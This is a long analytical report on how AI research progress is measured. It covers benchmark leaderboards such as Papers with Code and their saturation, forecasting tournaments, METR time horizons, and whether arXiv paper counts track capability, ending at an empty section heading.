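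## Tracking tasks and records with Papers with Code and its successors

A research topic can attract many papers for years while the systems built on it barely improve, so paper counts alone do not measure progress. Papers with Code, a free website that ran from 2018 to 2025, listed papers and recorded how well the systems they described performed on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva et al., 2022) described it as by far the largest collection of AI benchmark results.

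Papers with Code linked papers to their code and arranged their results in leaderboards. Each leaderboard covered one task, dataset and metric, such as image classification on the ImageNet photo collection, measured by accuracy. The leaderboards listed each result with its paper, so an analyst could follow the record, or best score so far, from one paper to the next.

### What a leaderboard adds to a paper count

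The table shows an invented leaderboard that goes through steady gains, stagnation and a late jump.

| Year | Papers reporting a result | Record accuracy | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 60% | – |
| 2 | 12 | 66% | 0.24 |
| 3 | 20 | 71% | 0.20 |
| 4 | 25 | 72% | 0.04 |
| 5 | 22 | 72% | 0 |
| 6 | 18 | 85% | 0.52 |

The paper count peaks in year 4, when the record hardly improves. More than half of the record's total gain comes in year 6, after the count has fallen for two years.

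The last column uses a measure from Ott and colleagues:

relative improvement = (new record − previous record) / (latest record − first record)

In year 6 this is (85 − 72) / (85 − 60) = 0.52. The measure puts accuracy, error rates and other metrics on one scale, but the values for any leaderboard add up to 1, whether its record rose from 30% to 90% or from 90% to 91%. Each new record also changes the earlier values. If the record reached 95% in year 7, the year 6 value would fall to 0.37.

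Ott and colleagues chart real examples of each of these patterns. Results on ImageNet improved steadily, those on UCF101 (recognising human actions in video) rose and then stalled, and those on PROTEINS (classifying protein structures) stayed nearly flat before rising sharply.

Ott and colleagues give three possible reasons for a flat record: methods have stopped improving, researchers have lost interest, or scores have reached the highest level the test allows. If papers keep reporting results on the test while the record stays flat, lost interest is unlikely to be the reason.

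### Half of the benchmarks were hardly used

Ott and colleagues used a full July 2022 export of the site to analyse all its benchmarks in computer vision and language, with records from 2008 to mid-2021. They sorted the tasks into a hierarchy by hand. They also had to establish whether higher or lower values were better for each metric. This was clear for 662 metrics, but the leaderboards were inconsistent for another 87.

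| | Language | Vision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one result | 346 | 601 | 947 |
| Benchmarks with at least one result | 1,318 | 2,447 | 3,765 |
| Benchmarks with results at three or more dates | 661 (50%) | 1,274 (52%) | 1,935 (51%) |

Almost half of the benchmarks therefore had too few results to show a trend. Use was also uneven. Among language datasets whose first results dated from 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as the rest combined.

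To study the patterns, the researchers kept only record curves with at least five entries spread over at least a year. That left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks, 17% of the total. (A benchmark can have several metrics, each with its own curve.) An algorithm that groups curves by shape put 460 (43%) in a group resembling steady growth, 378 (35%) in one resembling saturation or stagnation, and 241 (22%) in one resembling stagnation followed by a jump.

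The method rescales every curve to run from its own lowest value to its own highest, so a test on which systems got stuck at 40% looks the same as one on which they reached 99%. The 35% therefore does not estimate how many tests AI systems had mastered.

Missing results may have distorted the shapes as well. The researchers picked 20 datasets at random, found 7,595 papers that introduced or cited them, and read a sample of 365. Fourteen of these (3.8%) reported a new record, which implies about 291 such papers in all. The site had records from only 95, or about a third, though because the estimate is based on just 14 papers, the true share could be anywhere from a fifth to a half. If a record rose from 60% to 64%, 68%, 72% and then 76%, and the site missed the three steps in between, the leaderboard would show a sudden jump of 16 points instead of steady progress.

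The timing of gains in language research is more useful. Large improvements on benchmarks clustered slightly in 2018 and 2019, around BERT's release in October 2018. The number of papers on transformers probably began growing quickly in 2019 or 2020, so benchmark records may have started improving a little before paper volume rose. But the cluster is faint, and many of those benchmarks were new, which is when large gains are easiest.

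### Saturation in the tests of 2026

These figures describe AI before ChatGPT. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, first posted in February 2026) covers 60 text-based tests of language models. The study started with 190 benchmarks that appeared in 61 reports from major AI developers between January 2022 and November 2025. It kept those that at least five reports used and that had adequate documentation and leaderboards, then added highly cited benchmarks and others to fill gaps such as tests in several languages.

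They call a benchmark saturated when its best systems score too close together to tell apart and are near the highest level anyone has reached. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth scores with the uncertainty in that gap:

- standard error = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]
- R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error
- saturation index = exp(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores and n is the number of questions. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. The formula uses √n instead of the usual n because the tests range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, and the largest would otherwise dominate.

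By this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (0.7 or more), including 14 with very high saturation (0.9 or more). The share at 0.7 or more was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance.

The number of benchmarks classed as saturated depends heavily on whether the index uses √n or n. If the best system scores 92% and the fifth 90% on a 1,000-question benchmark, the index is 0.93 (very high saturation) with √n but 0.09 (low) with n. When the researchers replaced √n with n for all 60 benchmarks, the ranking stayed similar (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks kept the same label. The index is therefore safer for comparing benchmarks than for concluding that half of them are saturated.

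The index treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish a test that systems have mastered from one they are all stuck on. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that a new kind of model can make a stalled test informative again. They also found that tests with more questions were less saturated. This is partly due to the formula, because having more questions reduces the standard error, which lowers the index for the same gap. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, but only four of the tests were private.

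The 35% saturation figure for 2022 is based on the shape of record curves in vision and language, while the 48% figure for 2026 is based on the spread of the top five scores on popular text tests. Comparing them therefore doesn't show that saturation rose.

### Where leaderboards go wrong

Papers with Code relied on researchers to add their own papers and results, so its coverage depended on who contributed. It had nearly twice as many benchmarks in vision as in language, but this is weak evidence of how much research was done in each. Benchmarks can also be missing for work that people badly want done. In an earlier study, Ott's group found none for the tasks doctors most wanted AI to help with, such as documentation and administration.

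Scores on one leaderboard may not be comparable either. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaMA 65B scored either 63.7 or 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, depending on the software that ran the test. An analyst who took the lower score from one source and the higher from another would see a 15-point gain from a model that hadn't changed. The researchers also reran some published tests and found that one set of official zero scores came from blank answers, probably because of a fault in how the model had been running.

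Many scores come from the people who built the system, and few leaderboards check them. *Leaderboards de IA en Hugging Face* (Blanco, 2026) reports an audit of 44 official leaderboards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where none of the 1,108 results was marked as verified. VIDRAFT, the company behind the audit, makes a model that leads 11 of the boards, and its own scores were also unverified. An unverified score isn't necessarily wrong. The audit also found a first place that rested on a lead of 0.05 points, which is too small to count as progress.

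More results now appear without a paper. For example, the Hugging Face blog post *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, November 2026) reports staff tests of six open models on a Google engineering benchmark. A monitor that collects scores only from arXiv would miss these results.

A leaderboard can also stop receiving new results because its task no longer needs a dedicated system. A team that once built software just to judge whether a review was positive can now use a general language model, whose developer will report scores on broader tests. The old record stays unchanged even though systems may be getting better at the task.

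Cases where ability kept improving after a leaderboard stopped are hard to pick out because researchers abandon benchmarks so often. Ott and colleagues found that from 2019, well before general chatbots, many language benchmarks in every kind of task had no new records or no results at all. The most direct check is to run a current general model on the old test. If it far exceeds the last record, ability kept improving.

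### The closure in July 2025

Facebook, now Meta, acquired Papers with Code in December 2019. It closed the site on 24 July 2025, according to Coursera. Two days later, users found that the site's address redirected to a page on the code-sharing site GitHub and the search and leaderboards were gone. CSPaper, a forum for computer scientists, reported that many had seen no announcement. The address later led to Trending Papers, a page that Hugging Face introduced in partnership with Meta.

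The data survived because the makers had always given it away. Papers with Code's data page (2019) offered everything as five files, regenerated daily, under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit and on the same terms. Hugging Face hosts a copy, and its note on the files dates them to the end of July. Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* contains:

| File | Rows |
|---|---|
| Papers with abstracts | 576,000 |
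| Links between papers and code | 300,000 |
| Datasets | 15,000 |
| Methods | 8,730 |
| Evaluation tables | 2,250 |

The evaluation tables hold the leaderboards in 2,250 rows. Each row is a task with its datasets and results nested inside, so an analyst has to unpack the rows before counting anything. The rows can't be single leaderboards, since Ott and colleagues found 3,765 benchmarks in just two fields three years earlier.

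Hugging Face's *links between paper and code* table includes each paper's arXiv identifier, if it has one, so it is easy to join to arXiv's dates and categories. It also records whether the code is official. One of its first rows links an astrophysics paper on black holes to unofficial code that the paper doesn't mention. Someone measuring how often authors release their code should therefore keep only the official links, and count each paper once, because a paper can have several links.

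Hugging Face's *Trending Papers* replaces little of Papers with Code. It helps readers find popular papers and their code, but it has no leaderboards by task, no task hierarchy and no explanations of methods. It shows what people are looking at now, so in November 2026 it mixed that month's papers with others from as early as 2019.

Hugging Face has separate leaderboards for a set of official benchmarks, and its *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* explains how to read them with a program. VIDRAFT audited these leaderboards. They rank models by scores that developers upload, so they record claims about released models more than the history of research results.

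### The revival and Every Eval Ever

In May 2026 Niels Rogge, who works on Hugging Face's open-source team, launched a new Papers with Code at paperswithcode.co, which again has leaderboards by task. A week after the launch, Rogge's *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (2026) reported about 3,000 results, starting with models that Hugging Face's software library supports.

The new site is more useful than the old one for monitoring research. Its leaderboards can show several metrics, such as accuracy and speed. It also accepts work from outside arXiv, including blog posts and code repositories. Rogge gives the example of DeepSeek-V4, a model with no arXiv paper. When someone submits a paper, an AI system adds its tasks, methods, code and results, which should reduce the dependence on volunteers but can introduce its own mistakes.

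By August the site's search covered more than 110,000 papers, according to PyTorchKR's *Hugging Face가 Papers with Code 논문 11만 편의 하이브리드 검색을 만든 방법* (2026). That is about a fifth of the number in the archive. Rogge's *How Hugging Face Inference Endpoints, Jobs, and Buckets Power Search* (2026) also describes a command-line tool that people and AI agents can use to search the site. But one user's query log, *neurips 2025 paperswithcode artifacts*, shows that the site had some NeurIPS 2025 papers and returned "not found" errors for others, so an analyst can't assume that a paper missing from the site reported no results.

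Every Eval Ever, which Batzner and colleagues describe, collects scores from papers, leaderboards and the log files of testing software, and stores them in one format. By May 2026 it had more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Each record can include the test settings and whether the developer, an outsider or the contributor ran the test. When two sources give different scores, as they do for LLaMA 65B, the database keeps both.

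The settings are often unknown, and 98% of the results lack a record of which service ran the model. Coverage is best for text-only tests of single models. It also leans towards commercial systems, and five companies account for 23 of the 24 most frequently tested. The database is therefore better for checking a doubtful score than for judging which subjects researchers are working on.

Much of this now depends on Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy the company for $12.9 billion. Given the pending sale, anyone who relies on the archive should keep a copy.

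### Joining the archive to a live source

If an analyst simply adds results from the new site to the end of the archive, the number of results will appear to collapse in mid-2025. These steps help to avoid that:

1. Date every result by the first version of its paper, or by its publication date if there is no paper. With entry dates, everything on the new site would fall in or after May 2026.

2. Find out how incomplete the archive's last months are, because contributors often added results long after a paper appeared. The data that Ott and colleagues deposited come from the export of July 2022, so an analyst can count the results from papers of early 2022 in that version and in the final archive. If the earlier version has 60 and the final one 100, the archive probably lacks about 40% of the results from early 2025. The series should then end before those months.

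3. Choose a fixed set of leaderboards that exist in both sources, and check that the dataset, its version and the metric really match. Perplexity, for example, measures how well a model predicts text. Batzner and colleagues show that the same predictions from Llama 2 7B give a perplexity of 5.5 per token (a word or part of a word) and 8.8 per word.

4. Compare the two sources over a period that both cover. Suppose the archive has 400 results from 2024, while the live source has 100 from 2024 and 120 from 2026. Joining the archive's 2024 figure to the live source's 2026 figure gives a fall of 70%, while the live source alone shows a rise of 20%. Even that rise is reliable only if the live source covers both years equally well, and a new site that adds older papers selectively may not.

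5. Prefer records to counts of results. One missing paper in ten lowers a count by 10%, but it changes the record only if that paper had the best score. For 10 or 20 important leaderboards, it is practical to search by hand for records set between July 2025 and May 2026.

6. Keep developers' own scores apart from independent ones, and mark the change of source on the chart.

Any remaining break needs to be compared across leaderboards. If most of them change direction in the same month of 2025, the join is the likely cause, because real advances tend to reach different tasks at different times.

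## Comparing paper counts with measured capability

The number of AI papers on arXiv and the test scores of AI systems both rose throughout the early 2020s. This is weak evidence that they are related, because any two quantities that grow steadily will correlate closely even if they are unrelated. A better test is whether they speed up and slow down together. If paper counts follow capability, a year in which test scores rise more than expected should bring more papers than expected, in that year or soon after.

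### Why rising together proves little

Economists face the same problem when they try to measure how research effort turns into progress. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the available methods, starting from a standard equation:

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

A is the level of a technology, so the left side is its growth rate. I is research effort, θ sets the scale, and β measures how much harder progress gets as the technology improves. λ measures how strongly progress responds to effort, so if λ is zero, effort makes no difference. Anyone who proposes paper counts as a measure of effort should therefore first show that the equation predicts progress better with those counts than with λ set to zero. Erdil and colleagues report that measures of research effort often fail this test.

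One reason is that effort and progress often grow too smoothly. If the logarithms of A and I have a correlation of ρ, the data separate β from λ only as well as a sample (1 − ρ²) times the size in which the two were uncorrelated. For the United States from 1948 to 2014, the correlation between productivity and the number of researchers is 0.974, so the 67 years of data are equivalent to about three. From those data alone, the team could not rule out that research had no effect on productivity.

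The open-source chess program Stockfish gave a clearer result. Its developers test proposed changes on a shared platform, and the number of tests per day has gone up and down instead of growing smoothly. Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests as their measure of effort and found that it had a significant effect on the program's efficiency (p ≈ 0.004). They estimated λ at 0.39, so doubling the number of tests would speed up progress by about 31% (2^0.39 = 1.31).

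The longest comparison of AI papers with AI performance covers about five decades. In Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, research output depends on computing power K and the number of computer scientists L:

Y = A · K^0.2 · L^0.8

Computing power that doubles every two years would then double output every ten years (2 / 0.2), even if the number of researchers stayed the same. Papers and patents also took ten years to double, while benchmark-based measures took about 2.5 to 3 years. The equation fits all of these series reasonably well, but this is weak evidence for it because smooth curves usually fit each other.

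In the last decade of the data, paper counts usually fell below the model's predictions, while benchmark performance mostly exceeded them. One of the benchmark measures, an index Douglas and Verstyuk built from 8,858 task-dataset combinations, also rises when researchers introduce new benchmarks, so it partly measures research activity. Even so, it grew much faster than the number of papers.

### Surprises in the Metaculus tournament

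Comparing outcomes with forecasts is another way to remove the trend, since forecasters already expect it to continue. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) comes closest to a direct test. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from the forecasting website Metaculus, and 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. The questions fell into four groups: machine learning benchmark scores, the number of arXiv papers in particular subfields, computing hardware, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies.

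Each forecast was a probability distribution, so Prieto could find the true value's percentile in it. A result at the 90th percentile, for example, was much higher than forecasters expected. For benchmarks where a lower score is better, Prieto reversed the scale so a high percentile always meant faster progress. If forecasters have no bias, the percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100.

Across all 69 questions, the forecasters' overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated both the number of papers and the growth of computing hardware. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, though not by a statistically significant amount.

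The average percentiles for benchmarks and paper counts differed significantly. Their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap, and a regression comparing the groups gave p-values below 0.01. So systems improved faster than forecasters expected while researchers posted fewer papers than expected. If the number of papers had risen promptly with capability, both forecasts should have erred in the same direction.

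Prieto has two main doubts about this interpretation. Many of the paper questions covered only about six months, and over such a short period the count may depend more on conference schedules than on underlying growth. Most of the forecasts also came due before or very soon after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, too early to show how researchers would respond. Prieto adds that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results.

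The forecasts were also weak. Their average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all of Metaculus's questions with numerical answers, and about 30% of them did worse than a forecast that spread the probability evenly over the allowed range. A surprise therefore partly reflects the forecasters' mistakes.

The benchmark and paper questions were also not matched by subject. A tournament could show fast progress in language tests and slow growth in robotics papers even if papers and progress moved together within each field. If papers follow capability by a year or two, the unexpected benchmark gains should have produced extra papers after the questions closed, and papers on language models did surge in 2023.

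A later survey gave partly similar results. Epoch AI analysed predictions by 421 people for the end of 2025. Their median forecasts were close on four of five benchmarks but too low on the fifth, Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, where they expected 62% and the best system reached 82%. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advances in technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. That figure measures the public's attention, not researchers', and the survey had no question about papers.

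### Forecasts of the paper counts themselves

Several forecasting questions have asked only about the number of papers. At first sight, most of the forecasts look impressive.

| Papers counted | Forecast | Result | When forecasting closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers, 2019 | Median of 27,360 | 27,050 | 31 October 2019 |
| AI papers, July–September 2020 | Mean of 10,793 | 10,808 | 1 October 2020 |
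| AI papers, July–December 2021 | 1% chance of fewer than 26,000 | Fewer than 26,000 | 1 July 2021 |
| Few-shot learning papers, 2020–2026 | More than 20,000 | Due at the end of 2026 | 13 February 2025 |

The first and last rows come from Metaculus (2019, 2020), and the other two from the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2020, 2021).

The two accurate forecasts had a large advantage because Metaculus users could revise their 2019 estimates until ten months of the year had passed, and their 2020 estimates until the quarter was over. Even then, forecasters gave only a 56% chance to the correct range of 10,000 to 12,000 papers.

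The 2021 question is a much better test because it closed as the period began. Forecasters gave a 63% chance of more than 30,000 papers, and their probabilities imply a median of about 30,800. The true figure was at least 16% below that median. Doubling the count for July–September 2020 gives a rough half-year baseline of 21,616. Relative to that baseline, 30,000 papers would have meant growth of about 39%, but actual growth was at most 20%.

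The pandemic is a likely reason for the miss, because a forecaster who extended the extra growth of 2020 would not have allowed for the correction in 2021. The miss may therefore have little to do with AI. If the same correction lowered the counts in several subfields at once, the tournament's questions about papers were not independent, and Prieto's significance tests overstate the evidence.

### When "few-shot" changed its meaning

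The few-shot question shows another way a paper count can fail to measure what forecasters meant to predict. Few-shot learning originally meant training a system to handle a new category from a handful of labelled examples, such as recognising a bird species from five photographs. In its May 2020 paper on the language model GPT-3, OpenAI used "few-shot" to mean putting a few worked examples into the prompt for the model to imitate, without any further training.

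Researchers soon adopted the new meaning, and a paper on almost any use of language models might now report "few-shot" results. Metaculus opened the question in December 2020, when the change had just begun, and the count runs until January 2027. A keyword search counts papers using either meaning. If papers using the old meaning stayed at 1,000 a year while those using the new one rose from zero to 3,000, the yearly count would quadruple without any growth in research on the original topic.

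A count above 20,000 would therefore not show that the original line of research had flourished. Forecasters who expected that number because prompting was becoming common would have correctly predicted the spread of the term. For a question that runs several years, it is safer to set the definition at the start, with examples of papers that should and should not count, then check a sample each year.

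### How METR measures what AI systems can do

The best-known current measure of capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it would complete with 50% probability. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, and the AI system is usually several times faster.

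METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes an average of their successful times. It then runs each AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve, which can take this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a two-hour horizon and b = 1, the system would succeed on 67% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks.

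Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and software can score them. Ordinary work is usually messier and needs more background knowledge. METR found that AI systems did much worse when people judged the quality of the whole result.

The growth rate of METR's time horizon matters more than its exact length when comparing it with paper counts. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

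However, equal multiples of the horizon are not equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally difficult for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Horizon growth overstates how much leading models improved while their horizons were in the 2-to-30-minute range. GPT-5 had a horizon of over two hours by August 2025, so later growth is not overstated in this way.

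### Slower growth in papers, faster growth in capability

METR's measure now grows roughly twice as fast as it did historically. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts its doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about 3.6 months, or 110 days, by November 2026. Over the same years, growth slowed in arXiv's language category (cs.CL).

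| Period | Doubling time of task length | Growth in task length per year | Growth in cs.CL papers per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to early 2024 | About 210 days | 3.3-fold | Perhaps 68% |
| 2025 | About 135 days | 6.5-fold | 21% |
| 2026 | About 110 days | 10-fold | 19% |

The 68% is the rough estimate from earlier, and Contaldi measured the other two growth rates for papers. Paper growth fell to roughly half the fitted trend of 44% a year. The percentages in the last two columns are in different units, so the useful comparison is that one rate rose and the other fell, not the size of the gap between them.

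Other measures confirm the acceleration, at least for tasks whose answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures, and was best described by separate lines for ordinary language models and reasoning models, with the reasoning-model line starting higher and rising two to three times as fast.

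One of the three was Epoch AI's own index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework of this kind. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so that models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. This is useful for a long time series because most benchmarks saturate within years or months.

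The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It limits models to five attempts to submit working code, allows no outside tools, and has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use them to train models. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much in other areas.

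Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a stronger objection. Using figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's measure predict tasks 33 times as long as the ones AI systems complete in real work at OpenAI, and 41 times as long at Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than those extrapolations imply. If that is typical, the contrast with paper counts is smaller than the table suggests, but only a much larger correction would show that capability slowed when the literature did.

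The timing is also evidence against a close link between paper counts and capability. Contaldi estimates that growth in cs.CL papers slowed in February 2024, with a range from November 2023 to August 2024. That whole range is before OpenAI released the reasoning model o1 in September 2024. Progress sped up soon after the slowdown, so an analyst who took slower growth in language papers as a sign that progress was ending would have been wrong.

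### Why the language literature slowed

Some of the missing papers may have gone to the artificial intelligence category (cs.AI), which kept growing by more than 40% a year. cs.CL had 2,880 papers in September 2026, after growing about 20% a year for two years. At 44% a year, it would have had roughly 4,150. The gap of about 1,270 papers is about 42% of the increase in cs.AI over the same period, so a shift to cs.AI could account for it.

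It requires a big change in authors' habits, though, because Contaldi's counts include cross-lists. A paper that moves to cs.AI but keeps cs.CL as a second label still counts in both, so authors would have had to drop the cs.CL label altogether. This is most plausible for work that uses language models without studying language, such as software agents. Comparing the number of cs.AI papers in 2023 and 2026 that mention language models but lack the cs.CL label would show how common this has become.

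New researchers may also have stopped joining the category. The influx after ChatGPT could raise the growth rate only while it lasted. If 1,000 researchers each write two papers a year and another 1,000 join them, annual output doubles once and then levels off, even though nobody has left.

Saturation in this sense doesn't mean researchers had exhausted the subject. If they had, progress on language models should also have slowed. The end of ACL's embargo on preprints in January 2024 may also have contributed.

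Companies may also be doing more of the work internally without publishing it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. This shows that a leading company keeps findings about AI development private, but not that it used to publish more of them. A shift away from publishing would also have to be very large to slow growth in a category with thousands of papers a month.

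METR's tasks may also be a poor match for cs.CL, because they are mostly about software, while cs.CL includes translation, dialogue and linguistics. Paper counts grew for language models in software engineering, and for reinforcement learning in Du and colleagues' feed, while the language category slowed.

The slowdown seems most likely to have come from both the end of the 2023 influx and the spread of language models into other categories, because both fit its early date. Counting the papers that mention language models anywhere in computer science would test this explanation. If that count kept growing at 40% or more after February 2024, growth slowed only in the category.

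### Does volume follow attention?

The 2023 rush into language research is the best evidence that a famous product can change what researchers work on. The methods behind ChatGPT had been improving for years, but most researchers outside the language field took them up only after its release. Later gains in capability were larger by METR's measure but had no comparable effect on the number of papers in the language category.

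Attention to a topic can also produce many similar papers. *Position* (2024), which argues that machine learning researchers should publish more negative results, cites an estimate that the number of papers per month was doubling about every 23 months, or growing by 44% a year. It argues that the field has so many people that even researchers in specialised areas end up working on the same problems and reaching similar conclusions. It also points out that failed methods mostly go unpublished, so others may try them again. The paper does not measure this duplication, but if it is common, the number of papers will grow faster than the number of new findings.

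The main reply is that attention usually fades, yet cs.CL had about 44% more papers in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same months of 2024. If the researchers who arrived in 2023 had only been following a fashion, many should have moved on by then. Some of the attention seems to have turned into lasting effort, although people writing papers faster with AI tools also added to the total.

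More capable AI systems can also raise paper counts directly by making papers easier to produce. This is the most likely reason for the 2026 surge in mathematics papers. A count of AI papers would not have shown that surge, because it happened in a field that uses AI systems rather than in AI research itself.

### Does volume carry information about effort?

Most academic researchers publish, so paper counts can indicate how many people are doing research. In Douglas and Verstyuk's equation, labour has an exponent of 0.8, which comes from the share of revenue that American research companies spend on pay, not from an estimate based on progress in AI. With that exponent, doubling the number of researchers raises output by 74% (2^0.8 = 1.74), while doubling computing power raises it by only 15%. If the exponent is right, a count that follows the number of active researchers should be very informative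 about future progress.

Economists have used arXiv to study researchers. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) compiled yearly publication and citation records for 223,703 authors, using 115,235 machine learning papers from 1993 to 2021. The records end before ChatGPT's release, so an updated version would have to account for AI writing tools, which have made a researcher's papers a weaker indicator of the work behind them.

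Studies of the returns to AI research tend to measure effort by other means. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much less computing power a system needs for the same result, with the growth of research effort:

growth of effort = sum of (share of spending × growth) for each input

Research inputs include researchers and the computing power they use for experiments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers account for 40% of spending and grow by 20% a year, while computing power accounts for 60% and doubles each year. Research effort then grows by 68% a year (0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 100). A paper count that followed the number of researchers would grow by only 20% a year and leave out most of the increase.

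Even a perfect measure of research effort would not be enough to predict capability. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that some of the recent acceleration came from progress getting easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort. AI systems also add to research effort without adding to papers' author counts, and Davidson estimates that their work has already made research about twice as fast.

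The evidence that paper counts anticipate capability gains is better for individual topics than for whole arXiv categories. Papers on diffusion models and chain-of-thought reasoning became more common before the best-known demonstrations, DALL·E 2 and o1. But analysts picked these examples after they had become famous successes, and most fast-growing topics lead to nothing comparable.

For now, the volume of AI papers seems to show how many people a subject has attracted, usually after some visible event. It becomes a weaker measure of total effort as computing power and AI labour take over more of the work. The total has been a poor guide to the timing of capability gains, and in 2024 it indicated the wrong direction.

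### Pairing the surprises

A better test would be to forecast paper counts and capability for the same topics at the same time. An analyst could choose 20 tasks, such as code generation or speech recognition, that each have a clear set of keywords and a benchmark with a lot of room for improvement. Every January, forecasters would give probability distributions for the number of papers on each task that year and the best benchmark score at the end of the year. Counting papers over full years would avoid most of the distortion from conference seasons.

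The analyst would then record each result's percentile, as Prieto did, and subtract that year's average from both sets of percentiles. This removes the effect of shocks to every topic, such as a pandemic or a new rule at arXiv. If topics with surprising gains in capability also have surprisingly many papers, the two sets will correlate. With 20 topics, the correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

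Comparing each year's paper count with the next year's capability scores, and each year's scores with the next year's paper count, would show which tends to change first. The paper count would be useful for forecasting if it predicted later scores. If scores predicted later paper counts but not the reverse, that would mean researchers write about progress after it has happened.

The capability forecasts will be the harder half of the paired test. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that by March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and the forecast already looked much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November Kinniment and colleagues reported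 horizons of up to 27 hours, close to the original forecast, but on a new and harder set of tasks. Anyone who runs the paired test should therefore choose the benchmark and its version in January, and keep running that version even after a better one appears.

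## Checking for frontier work that is not posted

arXiv's machine learning category (cs.LG) received about 5,700 papers in September 2026. If a company that posted 50 of them had published nothing that month, the count would have been 0.9% lower, and nobody would have noticed. The volume of papers therefore can't show whether the leading AI companies still publish their most important work. A company can leave the method out of a paper, post the paper late, or publish somewhere other than arXiv, and an analyst has to check for each of these separately.

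### Papers and announcements without a method

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is on arXiv. It gives the model's scores on dozens of exams and benchmarks, and explains how OpenAI forecast some of its performance from much smaller models. But it describes GPT-4 itself only as a transformer that OpenAI trained to predict text and then fine-tuned with human feedback. OpenAI left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety. A count of arXiv papers still gives the report the same weight as the 2017 paper that explained how to build a transformer.

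Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reports that after ChatGPT's release, top AI firms asked employees to keep their advances secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers.

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024 with a blog post and a system card, but no paper on how it had trained the model. The post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI credited large-scale reinforcement learning but didn't explain the training procedure, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive advantage. A few days later CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that OpenAI had published little explicit information on how the training worked.

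### Embargoes and late system cards

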